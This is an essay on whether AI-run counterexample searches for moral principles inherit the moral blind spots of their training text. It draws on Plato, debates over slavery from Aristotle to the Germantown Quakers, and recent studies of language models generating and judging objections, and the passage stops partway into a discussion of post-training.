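# Whether AI searches for moral counterexamples inherit the blind spots of their training text

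## What a counterexample search is and what it means to share a blind spot

A counterexample search is a systematic attempt to find a case in which a stated moral principle gives a verdict that people ought to reject. Philosophers have tested principles this way since antiquity, usually a few objections at a time. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce thousands of objections and also judge them. Researchers can therefore test a principle against far more cases in an afternoon than a seminar would cover in a year.

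A principle survives a counterexample search if the search ends without an accepted counterexample. Survival after ten thousand attempts may not be strong evidence that the principle is sound, because the models learned to object from text written mostly by people who share the outlook of one age. If the principle contains an error that this age does not notice, a very large search may be no more likely to find it than a small one.

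### Plato's borrowed weapon

Plato's *Republic* contains the classic example of the method. Cephalus, a rich old merchant, says the best thing about money is that it lets a man die owing nothing to gods or men. Socrates takes from this a definition of justice as telling the truth and returning what one has received, then offers a counterexample. A man borrows weapons from a sane friend, who later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates suggests that it would not be just to return them, or to tell a man in that state nothing but the truth. Cephalus agrees at once, so the definition fails.

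Cephalus then leaves, and his son Polemarchus defends the definition by citing the poet Simonides, who said that justice is giving each person what is due. Socrates returns to the example of the madman, since the deposit is in a sense due to him. Polemarchus revises his view to say that friends owe each other good and enemies owe each other harm. Socrates objects that people misjudge each other, so a man who follows this rule will often help the wicked and harm the good. Polemarchus then adds that a friend must both seem good and be good.

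A counterexample search is a loop. Someone states a principle, someone proposes a case, and someone gives a verdict on it. If the verdict goes against the principle, someone repairs the principle and the repaired version is tested on the next case. The generator is the part of the search that proposes cases, and the judge is the part that decides whether a case counts against the principle. In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates does most of the generating, and Cephalus and Polemarchus are the judges, because a definition is rejected only when they concede.

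*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) starts from the same weapon case and gives both jobs to language models. One instance attacks a definition, another repairs it, and the cycle repeats, over twenty everyday concepts such as friend, game and lying. A model also judges the attacks, and five human raters score a sample for comparison. The judge chooses one of four verdicts. An attack succeeds if it shows that the definition includes too much or that it leaves something out. It fails if the definition already handles the case correctly, or if the case is too confused, unrealistic or irrelevant to test anything.

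The principle implies a verdict, the verdict is false, so the principle is false. Yet McAleer points out in *Fathers and Sons* that Cephalus had more ways to reply than he seems to have noticed. He could have accepted this implication and insisted on returning the weapon. He could also have denied that his definition has this consequence, or that a definition of justice must hold without exception (Aristotle thought that moral truths hold only for the most part). Brun (2017) makes the general point in *Thought Experiments in Ethics* that a counterexample can show that something needs revising but cannot by itself settle what to revise.

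McAleer observes that Socratic cross-examination tests whether a person's view is consistent with their other beliefs. Cephalus would not have been refuted if he had sincerely believed that a debt must be repaid even to a madman.

### A principle, an objection and a repair

On first hearing, most people would accept the principle that it is wrong to seriously harm someone without their consent for the convenience of others.

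Suppose a supermarket opens in a small town, so residents no longer have to drive to the next town to shop. The local grocer loses her customers, then her shop, then the house she had borrowed against. The harm to her is serious, she didn't consent to it, and the others gain only convenience. The principle therefore implies that opening the supermarket was wrong. Most people today would presumably say it was bad luck for the grocer, but not wrong.

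One could add "except through competition" to the principle, but that would exclude the awkward case without explaining why. Drucker and Mahowald sensibly told their models not to repair definitions by merely listing exceptions. A better repair uses the reason the grocer has no complaint, which is that she never had a right to her customers. The principle would then say that it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without consent, for the convenience of others, by taking or damaging something to which that person has a right. This version permits the supermarket to compete but still forbids a developer to burn down the shop to make room for parking.

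The repaired principle depends heavily on the words "has a right", so anyone applying it needs a view of who has rights and to what. Suppose a household in a society that regards slaves as property works a slave to exhaustion for its own comfort. By that society's standards, the household takes nothing to which the slave has a right. The repaired principle therefore doesn't rule this out, and a judge who grew up there will find nothing odd in that. The cruder original handled this case better, at least for anyone prepared to count a slave as "someone". A reasonable repair, made in response to an ordinary objection, has created a gap where people of that time are least likely to look.

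The principle is only that certain acts are wrong, so it isn't false merely because it omits the case of the slave. It is false if it is meant as a full account of this kind of wrong, because then any act it does not cover counts as permitted. Anyone who runs a search has to decide at the outset whether the principle is meant as a full account. Otherwise, wrong acts that it omits will never count as counterexamples.

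### The judgments that carry the weight

Philosophers who reject a principle because of a counterexample usually rely, whether or not they mention it, on reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls set out for moral philosophy in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of argument and theory. A person starts from considered judgments, meaning those they make when reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the outcome, and looks for principles that fit and explain them. Where the two conflict, the person may revise either, and they reach equilibrium when the two agree. Judgments still matter more than principles and theories, which have influence only so far as the person finds them convincing. Even an elegant theory must be abandoned if it still conflicts with the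 person's judgments after reflection.

Rawls's conditions don't guarantee that a considered judgment is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants, a person can be informed, calm, disinterested and grossly mistaken. Rawls would also let people discard judgments that they make with hesitation. The entry describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, muddled pull towards equality. Discarding this person's hesitant judgments would remove the ones that might have corrected the rest. The same could happen to a whole society, where a vague unease may be the only trace of an error that nobody can yet put into words.

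The moral philosopher R. M. Hare raised a related objection. According to *Richard Hare*, an online profile, he thought that even a reflective equilibrium could be unacceptably relative to culture, since so many moral intuitions come from the culture in which a person grew up. Defenders of the method reply that its usual, "wide" form also considers rival theories, psychology and arguments about where intuitions come from, which can expose a judgment as mere prejudice. This reply is fair when someone has produced the argument that exposes the prejudice, but less reassuring when the problem is that no one has.

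### What makes an error a blind spot

A moral blind spot is a serious moral error that most people in a given era, including the era's own critics, do not recognise as an error. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, applies the phrase to people such as crusaders, inquisitors and slave-owners who sincerely believed they were doing right, and argues that our own society probably has blind spots too. Three other failings resemble blind spots, and a counterexample search handles each of them differently.

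Ignorance of fact can lead to the same atrocities as moral ignorance. Williams compares two people who call for the extermination of the Jews, one because he believes that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, the other because he believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy against civilisation. Williams considers neither much guiltier than the other. But the difference is important for someone testing principles, because evidence against the conspiracy could in theory undermine the second man's reasoning but not the first's.

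Hypocrites, by contrast, know that their conduct violates the principle they profess, and they carry on because they benefit. A counterexample search is of little use here, since the fault lies in their conduct and the principle may be perfectly good. Williams accepts that some of history's wrongdoers were hypocrites but finds it hard to believe that most were pretending. He admits that he is no historian and that this is largely his own impression.

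Other possible moral errors are openly disputed. Williams lists abortion, mass imprisonment and the killing of animals for food as possible catastrophes, and many people may be badly wrong about each of them. But the objections are already in circulation, so a generator can find them, and a judge who rejects them has at least had to hear them. Williams contrasts these disputes with an issue that nobody has raised, and offers a candidate that few readers will have considered. The band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain might allow a dominant consciousness in one half to give orders to a subordinate one in the other, rather than uniting the halves in one mind. The United States would then contain some 300 million slaves. Williams presents this only as a possibility, and it depends on neuroscience as much as on ethics, so the line between an unraised moral objection and ignorance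 of fact is not sharp. But the example suggests that an unraised objection might at first sound far-fetched and be rather easy to dismiss.

Much of the history of moral error consists of cases where a few people objected and hardly anyone listened. The definition covers these cases because it requires only that most people miss the error. A critic can also see one error and miss another. After Polemarchus revises his rule for the last time, Socrates argues that harming people makes them less just, and that a just man cannot do this. He therefore rejects the rule of helping friends and harming enemies altogether. Paul Shorey, in a note to his translation of Plato, calls that rule the formula of traditional Greek morality and credits Plato with being the first to get beyond it. Yet the discussion never turns to whether slavery is just, even though, as McAleer notes, the first person Socrates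 quotes in the dialogue is a slave belonging to Polemarchus.

### When generator and judge learned from the same text

A learned critic is a person or system whose objections draw on inherited text. Medieval scholars trained in disputation and language models are both examples.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's internal numbers until it predicts well how passages continue in an enormous body of text, largely web pages, books and articles. Grammar, facts and habits of argument, including moral argument, all help with prediction, so the network picks up some of each. In post-training, people or other models write sample answers or pick the better of several, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. It seems plausible that pretraining strongly influences which cases a generator readily produces, and that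 post-training has more influence on which verdicts a judge accepts, though the two effects surely overlap.

Drucker and Mahowald's work hints at the first effect. They found that some concepts were harder than others for models to define stably or to attack. They suggest this is partly because philosophers have written at length about lying, consent and knowledge, so models may get decent definitions of these from their training text. They make this conjecture only in passing and did not test it. If it is right, we would expect models to do worse on concepts that philosophers have written less about, and worst at finding objections that nobody has made.

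Suppose the repaired principle about harm and convenience is tested against ten thousand cases, the generator and judge were both trained on text from one period, and no objection succeeds. The principle may be sound. Or it may have a flaw that people of that period also had in their thinking, so that the generator never produces a case that would expose it, or produces one and the judge accepts the principle's verdict. We would expect the principle to survive either way. Its survival may still show more than agreement with the beliefs of that period, since Socrates also had only the beliefs of his own time to work with, and he got past one of them by drawing out what his companions had already granted.

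## What earlier learned critics found and missed

Slavery is probably the best-documented test of how well learned critics can recognize the moral errors of their own age. Almost everyone now accepts that it was a grave wrong, and educated people attacked and defended it in writing for two thousand years. Williams takes the long record of such errors as a reason to expect more of them in our own society. The record also helps with the narrower question of why good objections to accepted principles failed. It probably makes the critics look more perceptive than they were, since we can only study errors that somebody eventually noticed.

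### Aristotle and the people who disagreed with him

The best-known ancient defence of slavery is in Aristotle's *The Politics*, written in the fourth century BC. He first reports, in chapter 3 of Book I, that some people say a master's rule over slaves is contrary to nature, that only law makes one man a slave and another free, and that slavery is therefore unjust. He doesn't name them, but their objection is general and clear, so people of the time could imagine the case against slavery.

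Aristotle replies in chapter 4 by describing a slave as a living tool that belongs wholly to someone else. He says masters would have no use for slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. In chapter 5 he asks whether nature fits anyone for this position. He sees rule and subjection everywhere, and thinks it is for the best that the soul rules the body, humans rule tame animals, and men rule women. He concludes that if some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, and bodily work is the best they can do, they too are better off with a master. He says such people can follow reason in others but do not possess it themselves.

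In chapter 6 Aristotle concedes that his opponents are right "in a certain way", because many people are slaves only under a convention that whatever an army takes in war belongs to the victors. The war may have been unjust, and the captives may include people of the highest rank, whom nobody would say deserve slavery. He observes that Greeks see this in their own case, since they dislike calling Greeks slaves and keep the word for barbarians (non-Greeks). He thinks they really mean the slave by nature. He ends by admitting that some actual slaves are not slaves by nature, and that when only law and force bind master and slave, the two are not friends and have no common interest.

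The whole defence therefore depends on the slave lacking the reason to direct his own life. Yet Aristotle also gives us grounds for doubting that anyone could check this. He says that nature aims to give slaves and free people different bodies but often fails, that the beauty of a soul is invisible, and that good parents don't always have good children. Athenians who bought slaves at market did not first test the slaves' reasoning. By Aristotle's own account, some of these buyers were holding people unjustly, but he doesn't say how to tell which ones or what they should do about it.

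A judge explains a case away by admitting its force but exempting it because of a false belief about the facts. Aristotle largely does this here. He agrees that it is wrong to enslave people who are free by nature, which would condemn most of the slavery around him but for his false belief that many barbarians are not free by nature. But he also makes the moral assumption that it is acceptable to own people who reason poorly, and better information about barbarians would not have changed that. He reports nobody who attacks this assumption directly.

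### Two objections that allowed no exceptions

Alcidamas, a Greek teacher of rhetoric, put the matter more flatly: "God set all people free; nature has made no one a slave." The line comes from a speech on behalf of the Messenians, a Greek people whom Sparta had held in subjection for generations. It survives because an ancient commentator quoted it to explain Aristotle's reference to the speech in the *Rhetoric*. So Aristotle had presumably met the objection that no one is a slave by nature.

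We can't know from one sentence how far Alcidamas meant to go. He was defending Greeks, and a speaker arguing a case may state a principle more broadly than he would apply it at home. The line is good evidence that a Greek of the period could conceive of the principle, but it does little to show that any Greek wanted to free his own slaves.

Some seven centuries later Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, went much further. His *In Ecclesiasten Homiliae* discusses a verse whose speaker boasts of acquiring slaves, after listing his house, vines, gardens and pools. Gregory says God gave humans authority over birds, fish and cattle, and a master who extends it to other humans sets himself up against God. He asks how many obols (small Greek coins) a human being is worth, if human beings bear the image of God. He argues that God also gave humans dominion over the earth, so anyone who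 sells a person ought to include the earth in the sale. He also asks what becomes of the master's ownership if moths eat the contract. Master and slave, he says, breathe the same air, suffer the same diseases, and face the same judgment after death.

Gregory relied on scripture that his congregation already accepted, and he needed no new facts about slaves. He attributed reason and freedom to human nature as such, which left no room for Aristotle's exception. Hart (2009), in *The ‘Whole Humanity’*, says that no other known ancient text, Christian, Jewish or pagan, condemns slavery so fiercely. Gregory's case is encouraging evidence that a learned critic can get past the opinions around him, but many others read the same scriptures and left nothing comparable.

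Scholars disagree about what Gregory wanted his listeners to do. Huffmaster (2019) points out that Gregory neither calls for abolition nor tells them to free their slaves at once, which makes it hard to accept Ilaria Ramelli's view that he intended an abolitionist sermon. By contrast, Huffmaster places Susanna Elm among the scholars who find the passage rhetorical at best and a slave-owner's hypocrisy at worst.

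It is also hard to say how the objection failed. If anyone wrote a reply, it is lost. The sermon was about confession, and Gregory used slave-owning as an example of arrogance, so his listeners may have gone home resolved to be humbler masters, without judging the objection at all. With most other preachers of the time, the failure was more likely an unproposed case, one that would refute a principle but that no critic puts forward. They had Gregory's premises but, as far as we can tell from what survives, did not draw his conclusion.

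### The debate at Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, halted Spanish conquests in the Americas because he had moral doubts about them. That summer he had a panel hear two scholars with opposing views. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*, defended the wars. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and bishop who had first gone to the colonies in 1502, argued against them.

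The procedure was close to a counterexample search. *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023) translates the papers that Las Casas published afterwards. Sepúlveda spoke first, Las Casas answered at great length, and the theologian Domingo de Soto summarized both. Sepúlveda had not heard Las Casas speak, so he took twelve objections from the summary and answered each one. Las Casas wrote twelve replies to those answers before the second session, in April 1551. According to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, the judges were theologians, members of the royal councils and government officers. None of the judges came from the conquered peoples, and the panel never declared a winner.

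Sepúlveda had already raised the most general objection to his own position in a dialogue of 1544, *Democrates Alter*. In the excerpts in Columbia College's *The New World*, the character Leopold says that according to the jurists all men were born free, and that slavery is a merely human law contrary to nature. Aristotle's unnamed opponents had said almost the same thing. Democrates, who speaks for Sepúlveda, replies that jurists use "slavery" for a legal condition that arises from force, while philosophers use it for inferior intelligence together with barbarous customs. He argues that people who are slaves in the philosophers' sense ought to obey their betters, who may make war on them if they refuse.

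A dismissed case is one that somebody raises and the judge rejects because he finds the principle's verdict acceptable. Democrates provides a nearly pure example. He calls the jurists serious and prudent, but sees nothing wrong with ruling slow-witted people by force. Sepúlveda also introduces Leopold as a German "somewhat contaminated by Lutheran errors", which probably made Spanish readers less receptive to the objection.

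To apply his view to the Indians, however, Democrates needs facts about them, and here he explains the case away much as Aristotle had. He says that they have no learning, no writing and no written laws, and that they eat human flesh. Mexico is a problem for him, since he also says its people had well-planned cities, trade and elected kings. He replies that houses and commerce prove only that the Mexicans are not bears or monkeys. He thinks their willing obedience to kings who own everything proves that they were born for slavery. Probably no evidence about how the Mexicans governed themselves would have changed his mind, since he counted even their order against them.

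Las Casas disputed Sepúlveda's facts. In his eighth reply, he said Sepúlveda should have consulted the missionaries who had spent years among the Indians instead of relying on the chronicler Oviedo, whose history, in his opinion, had almost as many lies as pages. Las Casas argued that the Indians were intelligent, had many just laws, and had made rapid progress in grammar, logic and music. He said they were barbarians only in the sense that many highly civilised nations had been. He added that an ancient historian had described the Spaniards before the Roman conquest as barbarous and savage, and asked whether Sepúlveda would have thought it right for the Romans to share out his ancestors and work them to death in the mines.

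In *In Defense of the Indians*, Las Casas leaves Aristotle's category of natural slaves in place. He accepts that there are barbarians in the strict sense, dull-witted and unfit by nature to govern themselves, but denies that the Indians are among them. He then challenges the moral assumption that Aristotle's opponents had apparently let pass. Even if the Indians had no keenness of mind, he says, they would not have to submit to cleverer people, and even a truly wise man would do an ignorant barbarian an injustice by taking away his liberty by force. Anyone who accepts this can keep Aristotle's category, but can no longer use it to justify anything Sepúlveda wanted to do.

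The two men still agreed on much that many readers would now reject. Both wanted the Indians to become Christians, and History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People* describes the question as whether war was a just means of speeding this up. Las Casas defended the Spanish crown's title to the Indies, provided it rested on peaceful preaching. Both accepted that the victors in a just war could enslave their captives. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Bartolomé de Las Casas*, he argued that the Spaniards' wars were unjust, so the enslavement that followed was illegal.

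*The Proto-postcolonial Colonizer*, a chapter in the volume *Another Life*, describes Las Casas as a former slave-owner who came to denounce slavery as an institution. He had once recommended bringing African slaves to the colonies, but later wrote with regret that enslaving Africans was as unjust as enslaving the Indians. At Valladolid, he needed only the narrower argument about unjust wars. Enslaved Africans were already arriving in Spanish America, but neither side seems to have included them in its case. We can infer little from this omission, because the panel was considering wars against the Indians, and debaters can leave out a case they are able to think of when the question is narrow.

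Las Casas's remarks about heretics are better evidence of a case that went unproposed. Sepúlveda had argued that the Indians' hatred of their conquerors was no reason to stop the conquest, since delirious patients also resent the doctor who cures them, a comparison he took from St Augustine. Las Casas replied that Augustine was talking about heretics, whom the church could force back to the faith because they had pledged themselves to it at baptism, while the Indians had made no such pledge.

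But neither had anyone baptized as a baby. Anabaptists had been saying since the 1520s that infant baptism was not valid, and rulers had put many of them to death, so the grounds for the objection were available, but neither disputant seems to have used them. The evidence here is stronger than silence alone, because Las Casas used the right to coerce heretics as a premise against a determined opponent who had every reason to attack his premises and did not dispute this one.

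### The Germantown protest

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, Garret Henderichs, Derick op de Graeff, Francis Daniel Pastorius and Abraham op den Graef, wrote the *Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688* to their monthly meeting about fellow Quakers who owned slaves. They began by asking whether any of their readers would want to be a slave for life, and reminded them that many people at sea were terrified of strange ships in case the crew were Turks who would sell them into slavery. They then appealed to the golden rule and added that it applies whatever a person's descent or colour.

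The rest of the argument also starts from beliefs Quakers already held. They believed stealing was wrong, and slavers had stolen many of these people, so buying them meant buying stolen goods. Quakers condemned adultery, yet some masters took wives from their husbands and gave them to other men. Pennsylvania allowed liberty of conscience, and the four saw no reason it should not allow liberty of body too. They asked whether the slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as the masters had to keep them enslaved. They also asked anyone who disagreed to explain how Christians came to have the liberty to treat people this way.

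The monthly meeting found the 1688 protest too weighty to meddle with and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which sent it on to the yearly meeting for the same reason. The yearly meeting, which Mueller quotes in *Protest, 1688*, thought it not "so proper" to give a positive judgment, since the case had so general a relation to many other parts.

The case had been proposed to the meetings in writing. Their notes do not claim that slave-owning was acceptable or dispute any of the facts. The judges withheld their verdict. For the slaves this was as bad as a dismissal, but the records of a counterexample search should distinguish the two. A judge who finds a case too large or too unclear to decide has not ruled in favour of the principle, so listing the case as a failed objection makes the principle look stronger than it is.

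Eight years later the yearly meeting did respond to a protest, this one from Cadwalader Morgan, a Quaker minister. Morgan had thought of buying a slave to free up time for other duties, such as going to meeting. He worried that the slave might run away, or misbehave while he was out, and cause him more trouble than he saved. After waiting for divine guidance, he decided that he was not free to buy one. The meeting advised Friends not to encourage bringing in more slaves. Morgan's protest dwelt on the inconvenience of owning slaves, and it got further than the Germantown protest's appeal to the golden rule, although by then more Friends may have been ready to listen. The Society of Friends officially denounced slavery 88 years after the Germantown protest.

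### Why they missed it

Some philosophers think that people in slave societies lacked the means to see that slavery was wrong. Michael Slote argued in *Is Virtue Possible?* (1982) that the ancient Greeks were unable to recognise its injustice. Gideon Rosen made a similar claim in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) about an ancient Hittite lord, who would have needed to be a moral genius to see it. Perhaps the best evidence for this view is how much was missed even by people who were clearly trying. Aristotle asked whether slavery was just, but could picture a household without slaves only by imagining tools that worked on their own. Las Casas gave up his own slaves and spent decades defending the Indians, yet he took years to see that the same wrong was being done to Africans, a delay that self-interest doesn't explain very well.

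Michele Moody-Adams rejects this kind of explanation. In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), she argues that people who take part in the wrongs of their culture often choose not to know what they could and should know, which she calls affected ignorance. Much of the history above supports her. Aristotle knew the objection, and the Greeks he describes understood that captives might not deserve slavery when the captives were Greek. Sepúlveda could have asked the missionaries. The Quaker meetings had an argument from their own principles and kept referring it to higher meetings until the last one declined to answer. Still, it is hard to prove that someone chose not to know. A person who grew up believing that barbarians cannot reason may not see any question to avoid.

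In *Aristotle on Natural Slavery*, El Nabolsy uses the Marxist concept of ideology to argue that we cannot understand Aristotle's account without considering his social and economic position. This could be true on either view, since people's interests can shape their beliefs whether or not they notice.

If Slote is right, the generator should fail because nobody will think of the case, whereas if Moody-Adams is right, the case will usually be available but the judge will find a way to avoid accepting it. On slavery in general, I think the texts support Moody-Adams, because the objection recurs from Aristotle's opponents to Germantown. Slote's view fits narrower questions better, such as the treatment of heretics, where even a brave and well-informed critic seems not to have noticed anything wrong.

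Elizabeth Anderson doubts that argument among learned people was ever likely to settle the matter. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), which draws on the abolition of slavery in Britain and its empire, she argues that people with power over others tend to reason in their own favour, and that argument alone seldom corrects them. She gives more credit to organised contention, in which people, including those the practice harms, press their claims through petitions, boycotts, protests and sometimes revolt. The chronology supports her. Arguments much like those of the Germantown Quakers had circulated for about a century before Parliament received some five hundred petitions against the slave trade in 1792. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and in 1833 Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

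The timing does not prove that the revolt changed anyone's moral judgment, since the revolt may only have made slavery more expensive to maintain. The Quakers are also a partial counterexample. They turned against slavery partly because members such as John Woolman spent decades visiting slave-owning Friends and reasoning with them. So argument sometimes worked, at least among people who shared the critic's premises and met him face to face.

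All of these explanations rely on documents written mostly by free people. No slave speaks for himself in Aristotle's treatise or in the Germantown papers. Even the free critics' words were nearly lost. Alcidamas's line survives through one commentator, and the Germantown protest was twice thought lost before it was found in 1844 and again in 2005. People who could not write, or had nobody to keep their papers, left much less evidence. We often have to infer what they thought from what they did or from their owners' complaints. The Germantown Quakers mention that people called the slaves wicked and stubborn, and slave-owners may have seen objections to slavery that way.

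Some slaves may not have objected to slavery as such, since some Roman freedmen went on to own slaves. But where slaves were a large part of the population, it isn't obvious that most people failed to see that slavery was wrong, so it may not have been a moral blind spot there. Mueller calls the Germantown paper the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. Enslaved Africans, who left no written protest, had rebelled on Hispaniola in the 1520s, more than a century and a half earlier.

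## How a language model runs the search and where it can lose an objection

A search that uses language models can lose an objection because the generator never writes it or because the judge turns it down. The first resembles what happened at Valladolid where, as far as we can tell, nobody raised infant baptism against Las Casas's view of heretics. The second resembles the Quaker meetings, which had the case against slavery before them but declined to rule on it. An objection that the judge turns down at least stays in the records for someone to find later, but if the generator never writes it, nobody will know that anything is missing.

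If the model loses the objection because its training text has the same gap, it has inherited a blind spot. But a model that agrees with present opinion hasn't necessarily inherited a mistake. Present opinion may be right, the developer may have trained the model to answer that way for its own reasons, or the model may be bad at the task. Most research so far measures how closely models resemble people today. To show that a model inherited an error, researchers would have to change the training text and see whether the error changed too.

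### What happened when models played the game

Drucker and Mahowald had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, play the counterexample game against itself. Each chain began with a short definition that Drucker, a philosopher, had written, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". Copies of the model then proposed counterexamples and revised the definition for ten rounds. The researchers ran six chains for each of the twenty concepts, or 1,200 rounds in total. In separate chains of fifty rounds, they picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash at random for each step.

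The model's objections varied in quality. One definition said that a game is an activity done for fun, and the model proposed a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying himself. Poker is still a game, and all five human raters (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) accepted the case, as did Opus when it acted as judge. Another definition required neighbours to live in close proximity, and the model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbour might be two miles away. The raters and Opus rejected this because two miles can be close in the countryside.

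The five raters judged 60 of the self-play objections and accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Comparing each rater's verdicts with Opus's gives 300 pairs, and the two verdicts differed in 108 of them. In 96 of those, Opus accepted an objection that the human rejected. In the other 12, Opus rejected an objection that the human accepted, and these cases matter more to someone worried about lost objections. The 32% average means that about 96 of the 300 human verdicts were acceptances, so Opus rejected the objection in roughly one in eight of the cases where a human accepted it.

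The human verdicts were also a weak standard. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of human raters scored between 0.10 and 0.38, and Opus scored 0.42 against the human majority. Four raters said that children's make-believe without rules is not a game, and the fifth allowed that one could plausibly call it one. Opus said it is a game and appealed to developmental psychologists.

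The objections got worse as the games went on. Opus judged 69% of the first objections in self-play valid, but only 17–30% of the sixth to tenth. In the mixed chains, the share fell from 48% to 9% over fifty rounds. The true rates are probably lower, because Opus accepted objections much more readily than people did.

The models seem to have run out of good objections while the definitions still had faults. In the mixed chains, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose for two rounds and then levelled off. Showing the models all the earlier objections and repairs made no clear difference. A search with ten thousand reported attempts may therefore contain far fewer real tests of the principle, most of them near the beginning.

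A lenient judge also leads models to repair faults that aren't there. Some repairs didn't last. A requirement that an expert understand principles, as well as know facts, was added and dropped about four times per chain. Each needless repair to a moral principle could open another gap like the one that the words "has a right" opened for the slave. It would be sensible to retest each new version of the principle against every accepted case.

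Drucker and Mahowald tested definitions, however, and one can decide whether make-believe is a game without making a moral judgment. Their concepts include lying, cheating and consent, but even there the judge only had to decide whether an act was a lie, for example, not whether it was wrong. The judge also accepted bad objections far more often than it rejected good ones, whereas a blind spot would make it reject good ones. But a judge that is lenient about objections to a definition of games might still reject a moral objection concerning slavery. The experiment shows how the generator, the judge and the repairs can go wrong, but it doesn't show that models share the moral errors of their time.

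The generator had to write realistic scenarios, and the judge could reject unrealistic ones. That is reasonable for a definition of a sandwich, but anyone who adapts the method to ethics should be careful with this requirement, because the judge would probably reject Williams's suggestion about slaves in divided brains.

### Why some cases never come up

A language model asked for a counterexample to the principle about harm and convenience will presumably tend towards noisy airports, polluting factories and ruthless developers, because people often write about these when they discuss such harm. Models can also recombine what they have learned, so they can produce a case that nobody has written down, though such a case is less likely on any one attempt. If an objection turns up on average once in a million responses, ten thousand responses have about a 1% chance of containing it.

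Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models often give similar answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly. They collected 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make of chatbots and had each model answer each request 50 times. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A score near 1 means two texts are nearly alike, and randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average score among the 50 answers was above 0.8.

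Different models also resembled each other, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82, so using models from several companies may not avoid the problem. Two models from the Qwen family gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of them wrote that time is a river.

In a September 2026 reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that such a program will rate two answers to the same request as similar even when their ideas differ. They paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less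 than a comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

The two groups agree that models most often compare time to a river. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of 750 responses did so, although time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The responses also included many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier, but much of this variety came from a few models that answered with a list of metaphors. Rewording the request made the most common idea less dominant, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

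A generator might be more inventive about moral objections than about metaphors. If it isn't, a large search could consist mostly of a few objections in many wordings. Whether that would be inheritance depends on why the models converge. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, mentioning pretraining data, post-training and contamination by text that other models wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be faithfully reproducing human habits, which would be inheritance. If people given the same request were much more varied, the narrowness would have come from somewhere in the training. Nobody has yet made the comparison properly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid volunteers, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

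A generator also has to notice which facts could matter morally, as does a judge reading a long or untidy case. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discerning What Matters* with two sets of twelve short stories. The first set came from published research and usually made the moral issue plain. Six models and a group of lay people listed the features that mattered, and nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the lay people, and none did worse.

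For the second set, the researchers used new stories, removed morally loaded words and mixed the important details with irrelevant ones. None of the models did better than the lay people, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score that implies it would win about 41% of direct comparisons with a lay answer. The lay people had a slight advantage, because the researchers had chosen the best of several lay answers to each story. But the researchers had also selected the answers from professional philosophers, who did no better than the lay people. Newer models may well do better than the ones tested.

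The result suggests that a model can miss what matters when nobody has pointed to it. But it isn't evidence of a shared blind spot, because present-day raters decided what counted, and a model would have earned no credit for spotting something that everyone now overlooks. The three weaker models missed things that ordinary people do see. Better models could overcome that more basic failure without getting any closer to seeing what people today overlook.

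### What post-training can take away

Some of a model's moral outlook forms before developers begin to correct its answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models, half of them only pretrained and half also post-trained. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they recorded the model's internal activity while it processed stories about that concern, then subtracted the average activity for other stories. The difference gave them a direction that in effect measures how strongly the model is representing that concern at a given moment.

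These directions also separated Reddit posts much as human readers had labelled them. When the researchers increased the activity along one direction, the model's moral answers shifted predictably. The basic arrangement was present after pretraining, and post-training changed parts of it.

This is fairly good evidence that models absorb the moral categories in their training text, which could affect both the generator and the judge. It doesn't show that they also absorb the text's errors, since someone can distinguish care from loyalty as most people do and still reach better verdicts than they do. But models would presumably absorb less of a concern that hardly appears in the text.

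In a common method of post-training, developers fit a reward score to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then adjust the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result. The formula multiplies each answer's pretrained probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the results to add up to one. The odds between two answers therefore change by a factor of exp(β × the difference in reward).

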